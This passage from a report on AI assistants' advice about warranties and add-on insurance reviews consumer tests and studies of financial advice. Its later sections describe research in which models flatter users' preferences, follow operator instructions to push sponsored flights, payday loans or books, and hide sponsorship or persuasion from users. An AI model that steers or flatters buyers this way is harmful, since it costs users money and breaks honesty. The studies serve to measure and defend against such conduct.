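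The assistant suggested GAP cover only for a car that was leased or bought with a loan. That condition is too loose, because an owner who owes less than the car is worth has no shortfall to insure. For a car that was already several years old, the assistant should have asked how much the owner still owed. Its estimate of the main premium was also doubtful. It quoted $75 to $110 a month, which over a year comes to roughly a third of the average for Austin it had given in its previous answer. A shopper can't work out a break-even probability from a premium that may be wrong by a factor of three.

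### The Which? tests

The UK consumer organisation Which? has tested assistants more systematically. In September 2025 its researchers put 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including whether they carried suitable warnings. They reviewed 228 answers rather than 240 because Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions.

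In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance, including insurance. The marking criteria were similar but not identical.

| Tool | 2025 test, 40 questions | 2026 test, 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | not tested |

The scores are averages of experts' marks out of 100, so ChatGPT's 64 doesn't mean that 64% of its answers were right. The two columns also can't show whether any tool got better or worse, because the questions changed.

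Both tests included travel insurance. In 2025 the researchers asked, "Do I need travel insurance?", and ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, which includes most EU countries. The law requires it only of people who travel on a visa, which UK travellers don't need. Someone who believed ChatGPT would have no reason to consider whether the cover was worth the price, though they may not have made a bad purchase, because travel insurance is often worth having.

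The 2026 error could have cost more. Researchers asked about travel insurance for pre-existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is a US practice. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who followed the assistants' advice might leave out an illness from last year and then have a claim refused.

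Another question in the 2025 test deliberately included a wrong figure, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when UK savers can put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, while ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing £25,000. A warranty question can easily contain the same kind of mistake, for instance if a shopper mentions that a third of washing machines break down.

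The assistants did better at asking for missing information. When asked how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools in the 2026 test asked about salary, and three also asked about the deposit. This is encouraging for the sixth point on the list, which depends on a similar detail, the shopper's savings.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests with ChatGPT's search tool switched on gave different results. Both objections are fair. The tests are too small to show how often assistants get insurance wrong, though they do show that assistants made these errors.

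### Sound advice on saving and investing

There is much better evidence on other money questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. GPT-5.2 answered the prompts, and a smaller model turned its advice into dollar amounts. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed such advice every year from the age of 22, through pay rises, job losses and market swings. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

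The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economic theory. A third of the survey's respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Almost everyone who followed the advice would hold diversified stock funds and have savings of more than $10,000 by age 30.

Ready cash came up in 84% of the answers, usually as a recommendation to build an emergency fund, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. This is Rabin and Bazerman's alternative to small insurance, and $10,000 would pay for 25 repairs at $400 each. The advice was weaker on using the fund. When simulated people lost their jobs, recommended spending fell by about half, in line with their income, even when they had enough savings to cut back less. This matters for warranties because an emergency fund can replace one only if its owner is willing to spend it on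 a repair.

Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated the preferences that would best explain GPT-5.2's advice and found a relative risk aversion of 5.3. At that level, the $100 warranty from the earlier examples is worth $28.55 and the $900 fire policy is worth about $3,270. An adviser with these preferences would correctly refuse the warranty and buy the fire policy.

Assistants may not actually give this advice, though. Choukhmane and colleagues did not study insurance, and Payne's experiments showed that a model's caution can change a great deal with the scenario. Advice on saving also relies on general rules that appear all over the internet, while advice on a warranty needs the failure rate of a particular product, which a model may not have.

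The advice also depended on who wrote the prompt. Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less, mainly because the model recommended saving less. Women's prompts led to 4.1% less.

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Assistants recommended a share of diversified stock funds 1.5 percentage points lower for women's prompts labelled as women's than for men's prompts labelled as men's. About two-thirds of this gap came from what women wrote and one-third from the label alone. If the same caution carried over to insurance, assistants would recommend cover slightly more readily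 to women, but nobody has tested this.

The details people leave out may matter more for warranties. Only 34% of respondents gave any dollar amount when describing their finances. In the March 2026 version of the study, Choukhmane and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 relied less on rules of thumb when they replaced the survey prompts with a detailed one of their own. The share of recommended retirement withdrawals at or below the popular 4% limit fell from 98% to 9%. Their prompt also told the model to act as a trained financial adviser, so the extra detail may not explain the whole change. Still, a shopper who states the price, the repair cost and their savings will probably get a better answer than one who just asks whether the plan is worth it.

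When the researchers submitted each prompt five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five answers. This is another reason to be wary of tests that record only one answer to each question.

### When the user sounds worried

Anxious shoppers are probably the most likely to overpay for cover, so it matters whether an assistant goes along with their anxiety. The closest evidence again comes from investing. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) asked seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what share of their financial assets 800 real US households should hold in stocks. Each household had said in surveys in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk it was willing to take. The researchers changed only that answer.

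When a household's two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt changed it by at most about 4 points. The models advised households unwilling to take any risk to hold 4% in stocks. In a separate test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to anyone who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth.

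*One Size Fits None* (2026) finds that models relied on clients' stated attitudes in the same way and largely neglected their capacity to bear a loss, which a suitable recommendation also depends on. If assistants treat worry about breakdowns the way they treat worry about stocks, they will tell a nervous shopper with $50,000 in savings to buy cover and a relaxed one with no savings to skip it. This is backwards, because the shopper with no savings is less able to pay for a repair.

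The comparison with investing is imperfect, because willingness to hold stocks is mostly a matter of taste, which an adviser should be slow to overrule. Worry about a breakdown often comes from a false belief about how likely one is, and an assistant can correct that belief without overruling the customer's preferences.

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice steadier. Warning the models that people's answers are unreliable reduced the swings in advice, but it also raised the recommended stock share for the most cautious clients from 4% to 22%, so the models were partly ignoring what those clients had said. Adding clients' answers to three more questions about investing also reduced the swings for most models, but it made the advice to different clients more alike by about as much. Asking a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, when a client changed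 an earlier answer and then said the change was a slip, the question cut the resulting change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. Clients who confirmed that they had changed their minds still got different advice. These replies were unusually clear, so real conversations would probably go less smoothly. For a warranty, an assistant could usefully ask how likely the shopper thinks a breakdown is, because the reply would help separate a false belief from a preference for certainty.

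Assistants may yield more to a user's preference than to a user's argument. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested whether models give up correct answers in financial tasks to please the user. Performance fell only slightly or moderately when users contradicted the correct answer, but most models failed when given information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. By analogy, "I always like to be covered" might sway an assistant more than "you're wrong, these break all the time".

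### The missing test

No published controlled test appears to measure what assistants advise on extended warranties, deductibles or add-on insurance. Of the nearest studies, *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, tests models' insurance knowledge and compliance with rules. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) covers insurers' own tasks, such as underwriting and claims. One model in it scored 97 out of 100 at picking out the details a premium calculator needs, but only 74 at personalised tasks such as recommending a product. In *InsurAgent* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 played homeowners rather than advising them, and greatly overestimated how likely such homeowners are to buy flood insurance.

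A useful test would include cases where the right answer is to buy, since an assistant could otherwise get full marks by repeating that extended warranties are a rip-off. The report's running examples provide four:

| Cover | Price | Buyer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance warranty | $100 | Has $50,000 | Refuse |
| Appliance warranty | $20 | Has $50,000 | Buy, as the expected loss is $28 |
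| Appliance warranty | $100 | Lives on $600 a month, no savings or credit | Buy |
| Fire policy | $900 | Has $150,000, mostly in the house | Buy |

Each case would have a neutral wording, one that says the buyer dreads a breakdown or a fire, and one that slips in a false figure. In the first case, the false figure could be the shopper's claim that a third of these machines fail. At 33% the expected loss is $132, so an assistant that accepts the figure will recommend the warranty. The assistant should give the same facts in response to the fearful wording as to the neutral one. The researchers could then have the shopper reply either that this settles it or that they still want the cover, and a good assistant would respect the choice of a shopper who still wants it.

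Researchers testing assistants' advice on cover would have to know the true failure rates but leave them out of some prompts, to see whether the assistant looks them up, asks for them or ignores them. Finding reliable product facts may be the hardest part. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) checked 3,129 car recommendations against buyers' stated requirements for the drivetrain or transmission, but could reach a clear verdict on only 390, of which 34 conflicted with the requirements.

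Their method of separating the stages of advice would also be useful here, because marking only the final recommendation would treat different failures as the same. An assistant that gives a 30% failure rate for a machine with a true rate of 7% needs better data, while one that gives the right rate and still recommends the $100 plan needs better reasoning or a weaker tendency to please the user.

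Cost is not much of an obstacle. If 100 shoppers each wrote their own version of the twelve prompts, and researchers put every version to seven assistants five times, the study would produce 42,000 answers. Bakshi and colleagues sent 77,014 requests for about $162, but their models returned only a short recommendation. Full answers with web searches would cost more, though probably still far less than paying experts to mark them.

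## Whether AI advice corrects buyers' mistakes

Even perfect advice about warranties helps only buyers who ask for it, understand it and act on it, and some buyers drop out at each step. If 50% of people about to make a bad purchase ask an assistant, 80% of those who ask understand the answer, and 50% of those who understand it follow it, the advice prevents 20% of the bad purchases (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5).

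Nobody appears to have measured these shares for extended warranties. The closest field evidence comes from prescription-drug insurance, and the rest comes from savings accounts, pensions, charity donations and hypothetical scenarios. In nearly all of these studies, the adviser had nothing to gain from the sale.

### Asking for advice

Members of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, get their prescription-drug cover from private insurers. They can change plans every autumn, but fewer than 10% do in a typical year. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024) tested whether an online tool would help them choose. The tool, which was not a language model, imported each person's prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what they would spend under each plan. It then combined that estimate with the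 government's star rating for quality to give each plan a score out of 100.

According to an earlier version of the study, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale's *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019), the researchers invited 29,451 patients of a Californian medical group and offered a $50 gift certificate for completing a survey, but only 1,185 (4%) signed up. Of everyone invited, 69% had used their online medical records in the previous three years, compared with 96% of those who signed up. The volunteers were also healthier and more likely to be white, and they lived in richer neighbourhoods.

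Even among the volunteers, the people who sought advice needed it least. Participants found out whether they had access to the tool only when they logged in to the study website. In the control group, which had no access, people who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to switch plans than people who didn't. An enrolment reminder on the website may explain a little of the gap, but most of the people who logged in were probably shopping around already.

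Bundorf and colleagues also used machine learning to predict how strongly each of the 29,451 people would have responded to the advice. The predicted effect on switching was 3 to 4 points larger for people who stayed out of the trial than for those who joined. It was largest for older people, women, non-white people and those who rarely used their online records. These predictions are uncertain because the trial was too small to show that the effect differed between people.

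Some people turn down advice that could benefit them. Someone who seldom uses a computer may reasonably decide that an online tool is too much trouble, while others may underestimate what they could gain. Underestimating the gain seems more important for warranties, since asking an assistant takes a minute. A shopper who believes that a fifth of televisions break down has no reason to suspect that the warranty is a bad deal, and so no reason to ask.

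Buyers of add-on insurance have even less opportunity to seek advice than Medicare members, who had almost two months to choose a plan. Most of the add-on GAP buyers in Harris Interactive's survey first considered the cover on the day they bought it and didn't shop around. People who don't compare prices probably don't consult an assistant either, although the survey predates today's assistants. If so, the people most at risk of buying poor cover are among the least likely to ask for advice, and the share of shoppers who use assistants overstates the share of bad purchases that advice can prevent.

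One solution is to give people advice before they ask for it. Two of the trial's researchers suggest sending people personalised recommendations that they can read without going online (SIEPR, *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*). Another option is to give the tool to someone the buyer is already talking to. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied about 800 agents who helped retirees choose health insurance by phone. In 2015, the average retiree chose a plan that cost $1,260 more than the best one available. By 2017, the agents' software displayed an AI-generated assessment of each plan by default, and choices were $278 better on average. The weakest agents improved the most, and calls were about 20% shorter.

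This result calls for caution because Gruber and colleagues compared two periods instead of assigning the tool to agents at random, and all four researchers own stakes in the company that makes it. The agents also still made expensive mistakes, since the $278 improvement was only about 22% of the original loss.

### Understanding the answer

*Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two FCA pilots that tested how well people understand guidance from language models. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms. FCA staff rated the definitions at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The best GPT-4 definitions were suitable for readers aged 9 to 10, while the human-written originals needed a reading age of 14 to 16.

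Simpler wording did not always make an idea easier to understand. The prompt asked the models to write for an eight-year-old, and one definition compared an annuity to a birthday cake shared out over time. A reader then has to work out what the comparison means in money terms. The staff's ratings also had little connection with the automated readability scores, so a low reading age is weak evidence of a good explanation.

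The second pilot tested guidance on 9,305 UK adults. They played a saver who could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. They chose between four types of account, and the right answer was a regular saver account. One group read human-written questions and answers on a web page, a second had the same page and could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot.

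| | Web page | Web page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |
| Answered questions about savings accounts correctly | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Answered questions about compound interest correctly | 87% | 88% | 86% |
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance, but this explains only part of the group's poor choices. Members who asked the chatbot at least one follow-up question were presumably keener than average, yet they chose the right account only 40% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's larger blocks of text were harder to use, but the wording and the layout both differed from the web page, so the pilot can't separate their effects.

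The pilot is a poor guide to current assistants. Participants could only pick from three prepared questions with prepared answers. The models are also old. The first pilot used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chatbot's text was written before June 2025. A live assistant that answers users' own questions might do much better, or it might make the kinds of errors that FCA staff removed from the prepared text.

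The discouraging results for the web page don't depend on any model. People who read it answered 85% of the factual questions correctly, but only half chose the right account, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Many evidently understood the accounts without working out which one suited the saver. A warranty buyer could likewise understand the failure rate and the repair cost but never compare the expected loss with the price. An assistant should therefore multiply the failure rate by the repair cost, compare the result with the price, and state the conclusion.

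Whether people like an assistant is a poor measure of whether it helps them. Ahmed and colleagues found that participants who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions, even though it had not helped them choose.

### Facts and recommendations

The drug-insurance trial shows the effect of adding a stated conclusion to the information buyers see. Both groups with access to the tool saw the same costs and star ratings, with the plans in the same order. One group also saw overall scores and a "recommended for you" label on the top three plans.

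In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Offering the facts alone raised this by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while offering the facts and the recommendation raised it by 8 points. Since about four in five people with access used the tool, the effect on users was about 10 points. People in the recommendation group also chose plans that promised savings about 80% larger than the control group's, but 83% of them spent more than an hour choosing, compared with 75% of the control group.

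Bundorf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which advice can change a choice. In "learning", people correct their beliefs about a product. In "interpretation", they change how much its features matter to them. A simplified version of their model gives each plan a value of

value = −a × cost + b × stars + c × brand

where brand is 1 for a plan from a well-known insurer and 0 otherwise. Learning corrects the cost and the stars, while interpretation changes a, b and c. The most a person will pay for an extra star is b/a.

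The tool calculated the score from the cost and the star rating, so it contained no new facts. Yet people who saw the recommendation were willing to pay 37% less for an extra star than people who saw only the facts, and 14% less for the most popular brand. This suggests that people needed more than the facts.

These weights come from people's choices, so the trial can't show that anyone's values changed. Someone who trusted the label and picked a recommended plan without further thought would produce much the same estimates. In either case, the recommendation influenced purchases in a way that the facts alone did not.

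Telling a warranty buyer that "7% of these machines fail" works through learning. Advice such as "Skip it, because you could afford the repair" also works through interpretation, since the adviser is telling the buyer how much a repair bill should matter. That influence is welcome if the buyer overweights the risk by mistake, but less so if the extra weight reflects a preference. A dishonest adviser could use the same influence. The next section describes an experiment on fund choice that tests both helpful and harmful advice.

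People also have to trust the recommendation. *An evaluation of strategies commonly used by health advocate programs* reports an experiment on choosing health-care providers that did not involve AI. Recommendations changed choices more than testimonials or waived fees did, but mistrust weakened their effect.

### An assistant called Pip

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested whether a language model could correct several well-known biases. It randomly divided 3,793 UK and US adults into four groups. One group had no help. Another could chat with Pip, an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but their version of Pip asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

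Each scenario came in two versions, and a bias shows up as a gap between people's answers to them.

| Bias | What differed between the versions | Gap without Pip | Gap when people had to use Pip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already paid £300 or £30 for a hotel room, when a better room was free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's sensible choice of route had turned out badly or well | 32 points | 10 points |
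| Anchoring | Whether people saw the random number 50,000 or 100 before estimating daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect | Whether a magazine also offered a pointless third subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

Pip reduced the first three biases but made the decoy effect worse. The choice was between a cheap online subscription and an expensive bundle of the online and print editions. The decoy was a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle, which made the bundle look like a bargain. Pip could recognise the decoy and explain that it pushes people towards the bundle, then recommend the bundle anyway because it was clearly better than the decoy.

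An assistant could make a similar mistake with protection plans. If a shop offers two years of cover for $95 and three years for $100, the three-year plan is obviously better, and the assistant might recommend it without considering whether the buyer needs either plan.

Optional access to Pip did much less, significantly reducing only anchoring, where the gap fell to about 10,000 births. A plausible reason is that people asked for help because they knew they had no idea how many babies are born each day, but saw no need for it with the hotel room or the taxi route. The reflective version did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but it made people's answers to a pair of moral dilemmas more consistent.

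The benefits did not carry over to later decisions. BIT took Pip away and gave everyone two new scenarios, one with a decoy gym membership and one with a cinema ticket they had already paid for, and found no significant differences between the groups. Pip apparently helped people with the immediate decision without teaching them to make later ones, so shoppers may need to ask for advice on each purchase.

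All of these results are less certain than the table suggests, because many people left before the end. Among people without Pip, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use it and 65% of those with the reflective version. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and forcing people to consult it drove many of them away. According to BIT's worst-case calculations, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse if those who left would have answered very differently from those who stayed. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the model is more than a year old.

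### How far people follow advice

People often follow advice only partially. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two portfolios that GPT-4-era models had produced in 2024, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choice.

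The final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Roughly a fifth of participants changed nothing, and those who revised generally moved about halfway toward the recommendation. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

A warranty is a yes-or-no decision, so going halfway may or may not be enough. Suppose an assistant tells a buyer that the true failure rate is 7%, and the buyer moves only part of the way from their original belief. With ordinary probability weighting, the most they would then pay for the warranty on a $400 repair is:

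| Original belief | No advice | Moves 37% of the way | Moves halfway | Accepts 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $103 | $87 | $81 | $55 |
| 33% | $139 | $113 | $103 | $55 |

The first buyer refuses the $100 warranty after even a small correction. The second, whose belief matches the median guess in one of the washing-machine surveys, still buys it after moving halfway toward the advice. Following advice only partway is therefore most harmful for people with the least accurate beliefs.

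However, buyers may accept a failure rate more readily than advice about a portfolio. In Abito and Salant's warranty experiment, people who learned the failure rate before naming a price typically seemed to accept it completely. Choi's participants received advice after they had chosen a portfolio, and people tend to stick to their decisions. If this explains the difference, an assistant should give the failure rate before asking what the buyer thinks of the warranty.

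Partial compliance also limits the damage from bad or erratic advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted the same prompt repeatedly, they found that most of the variation in the recommended amounts came from differences in the advice itself. At Choi's rate, a little over a third of such differences would affect what people do.

During a conversation, an AI's advice may also move towards the user's own view. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking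 to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount to a user, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It also affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A model might therefore call a protection plan sensible when a shopper begins with "I'm thinking of getting the protection plan", even if it would refuse the plan when choosing for itself. Agreeing is easier to defend for a donation, which has no right answer, than for a warranty whose buyer is wrong about the failure rate.

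### When a failure rate is enough

An assistant can most easily help buyers who overestimate the risk, because it can tell them the failure rate they are missing. Pip reduced anchoring in a similar way. When people had a reliable figure for daily births, the random number had little influence on their estimates. But an assistant that gave the wrong failure rate would influence buyers just as much.

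Probability neglect is harder to correct, because the buyer may already have the probability and not use it. The taxi scenario comes closest to testing this. Participants read that an accurate app put the chance of arriving late at 15% on one route and 11% on the other. After the driver took the 11% route and the passenger missed a flight, many participants switched to the 15% route, giving one bad journey more weight than the probabilities they had been shown.

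Someone whose last washing machine broke just after its guarantee ran out is in a similar position, and telling them that 7% of the new machines fail may achieve little. Having to consult Pip cut the effect of the bad journey by about two-thirds, which suggests that advice can reduce neglect if the adviser applies the probability to the decision. For a warranty, the assistant could compare the failure rate with the break-even probability and add that one breakdown barely changes the odds for a different machine.

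The taxi scenario is only loosely comparable to buying a warranty, because it involved two similar risks and no premium. Getting people to ask for advice is also a problem. Optional access to Pip did not significantly reduce outcome bias, and a buyer who is ignoring the probability of a breakdown is unlikely to ask an assistant about it.

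## How a selling assistant can steer buyers

Unlike the advisers in most of the studies so far, a shop's own assistant works for a business that profits when people buy cover. Steering means moving a user towards an option because it benefits the seller or the business that runs the assistant.

### What an honest answer costs the shop

Suppose, for illustration, that a shop keeps $50 of every $100 warranty it sells. If 25 of every 100 television buyers take the warranty, roughly the share in Abito and Salant's data, the shop earns $1,250 from those warranties. In their simulation, warranty sales fell by over 90% once buyers used the true failure rates. An assistant that told every buyer the failure rate, and was believed, could therefore cost the shop more than $1,100 per 100 televisions sold. If the assistant instead persuaded ten more of those 100 buyers to take the warranty, the shop would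 earn another $500.

The operator of a general assistant such as ChatGPT has less reason to steer buyers. If subscriptions pay for the assistant, the operator gains nothing when a user buys a protection plan, but advertising gives it an incentive to influence the choice. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of how assistants combine advertising with subscriptions, gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. It also notes that this can hurt the operator, because users who suspect commercial influence may trust the answers less.

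### How a sales target gets in

The simplest way for an operator to steer buyers is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model gets before the conversation starts and that users normally don't see. The operator can also control which plans the assistant finds and how they are ranked. Even an honest assistant won't find a rival's cheaper plan if it can search only the shop's own catalogue. Training can steer buyers too, because a developer who rewards a model for conversations that end in a sale may teach it to leave out failure rates, without anyone asking for that.

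Instructions are the easiest of these to test. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but let the models decide. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one that cost about half as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have replaced all four, so the spread is more informative than any one figure. A shop that wants its assistant to promote expensive products can choose a model that is more likely to do so.

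In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of the cases where they brought up the alternative.

Telling a model to put the customer first is not a reliable fix. It worked at least partly for most of the models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

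Asking for a neutral comparison table first may be a better defence for users. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models, mostly newer open ones. When the user asked for the table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two older OpenAI models.

A comparison table helps more with flights than with warranties. A table of flights shows the cheaper one, but the main alternative to a warranty is buying nothing, which sellers don't list as an option. In another of the tests that Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated, the user was short of money and the sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. Comparing lenders would not help a user who shouldn't take out such a loan at all, and a table of three protection plans has the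 same weakness. A shopper could ask for a row for going without cover and a column for the chance of a repair, though nobody appears to have tested whether that works.

### Misleading with true statements

A selling assistant doesn't have to lie. Take the $100 warranty again, and suppose it runs for three years, during which 7% of the appliances need a $400 repair. If breakdowns are independent and equally likely in every year, all of these statements are true:

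| True statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A repair costs $400. | 93 of 100 buyers won't need one while the plan runs. |
| The plan costs just $2.78 a month. | The expected repair cost is 78 cents a month. |
| More than one in five of these machines need a repair within ten years. | The plan ends after three. |
| Half of all homes with ten appliances like this have a breakdown within three years. | The plan covers one appliance. |

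The repair bill can lead buyers to ignore how likely a repair is, an error called probability neglect. The monthly price makes the premium look small, as it seems to have done in the FCA's shopping experiment. A buyer who applies the ten-year figure to the plan overestimates the chance of a repair, treating it as 21.5% instead of 7%. With ordinary probability weighting, that raises the most they would pay from $55 to $107, just enough for the shop to make the sale.

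In a conversation, the seller can choose which of these statements to use on each shopper, while a printed leaflet can use them all but has to use the same ones on everybody. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) cites research showing that language models can infer personal details, preferences and thinking patterns from routine questions. For example, if a shopper mentions that their last washing machine flooded the kitchen, the assistant can infer which pitch is likely to work.

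An assistant can also keep selling after a customer says no. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented chat in which a customer wants a bag and the chatbot suggests a matching laptop sleeve. The customer declines and then hesitates, and the chatbot mentions good reviews, a limited-time offer and finally a discount, until the customer buys both. If the sleeve were a protection plan, this would be an ordinary add-on sale.

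### Two index funds

Whether steering harms people is easiest to see when one option is plainly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed such a choice. Participants first decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests x units per period therefore ends up with

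Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth is the same in both lines, so which provider is better doesn't depend on the market or on how cautious the investor is. A is better at x = 45 (39.1 against 37.8) and B is better at x = 100 (91.2 against 89.2), with the ranking changing between 66 and 67 units.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which found the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a provider to promote. Other investors got advice from a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider.

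| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending only on its instructions.

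Financial literacy didn't protect people much. Investors who put in at least 67 units had higher financial literacy on average. Of these, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, compared with about 48% when the chatbot promoted the worse provider.

Each provider had one fee that was lower than its rival's, so the chatbot could recommend either one by truthfully citing its lower fee. The same is possible with insurance, since a policy with a lower premium often has a higher deductible. Greubel and colleagues found that about 91% of the AI conversations mentioned fees, but they don't report how many of the arguments were misleading.

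Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosure made no measurable difference, but it revealed only that there was a conflict of interest, not which provider would trigger the bonus. A message such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose Provider A" would be a fairer test of disclosure.

The chatbot clearly beat the lay advisers, but its lead over the professionals is much less certain. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the adviser promoted the worse provider, the difference from the chatbot was under 4 points and could easily be chance. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites two reviews of earlier research that found AI models about as persuasive as people. That would be enough for a retailer, which can put a chatbot, but not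 a trained salesperson, in front of every online customer.

In the experiment, choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 10 pence at the index's expected growth, so few people had much reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. Someone about to spend $100 on a warranty might be more careful.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a more natural shopping task. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly picked one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

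| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

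Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the model to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

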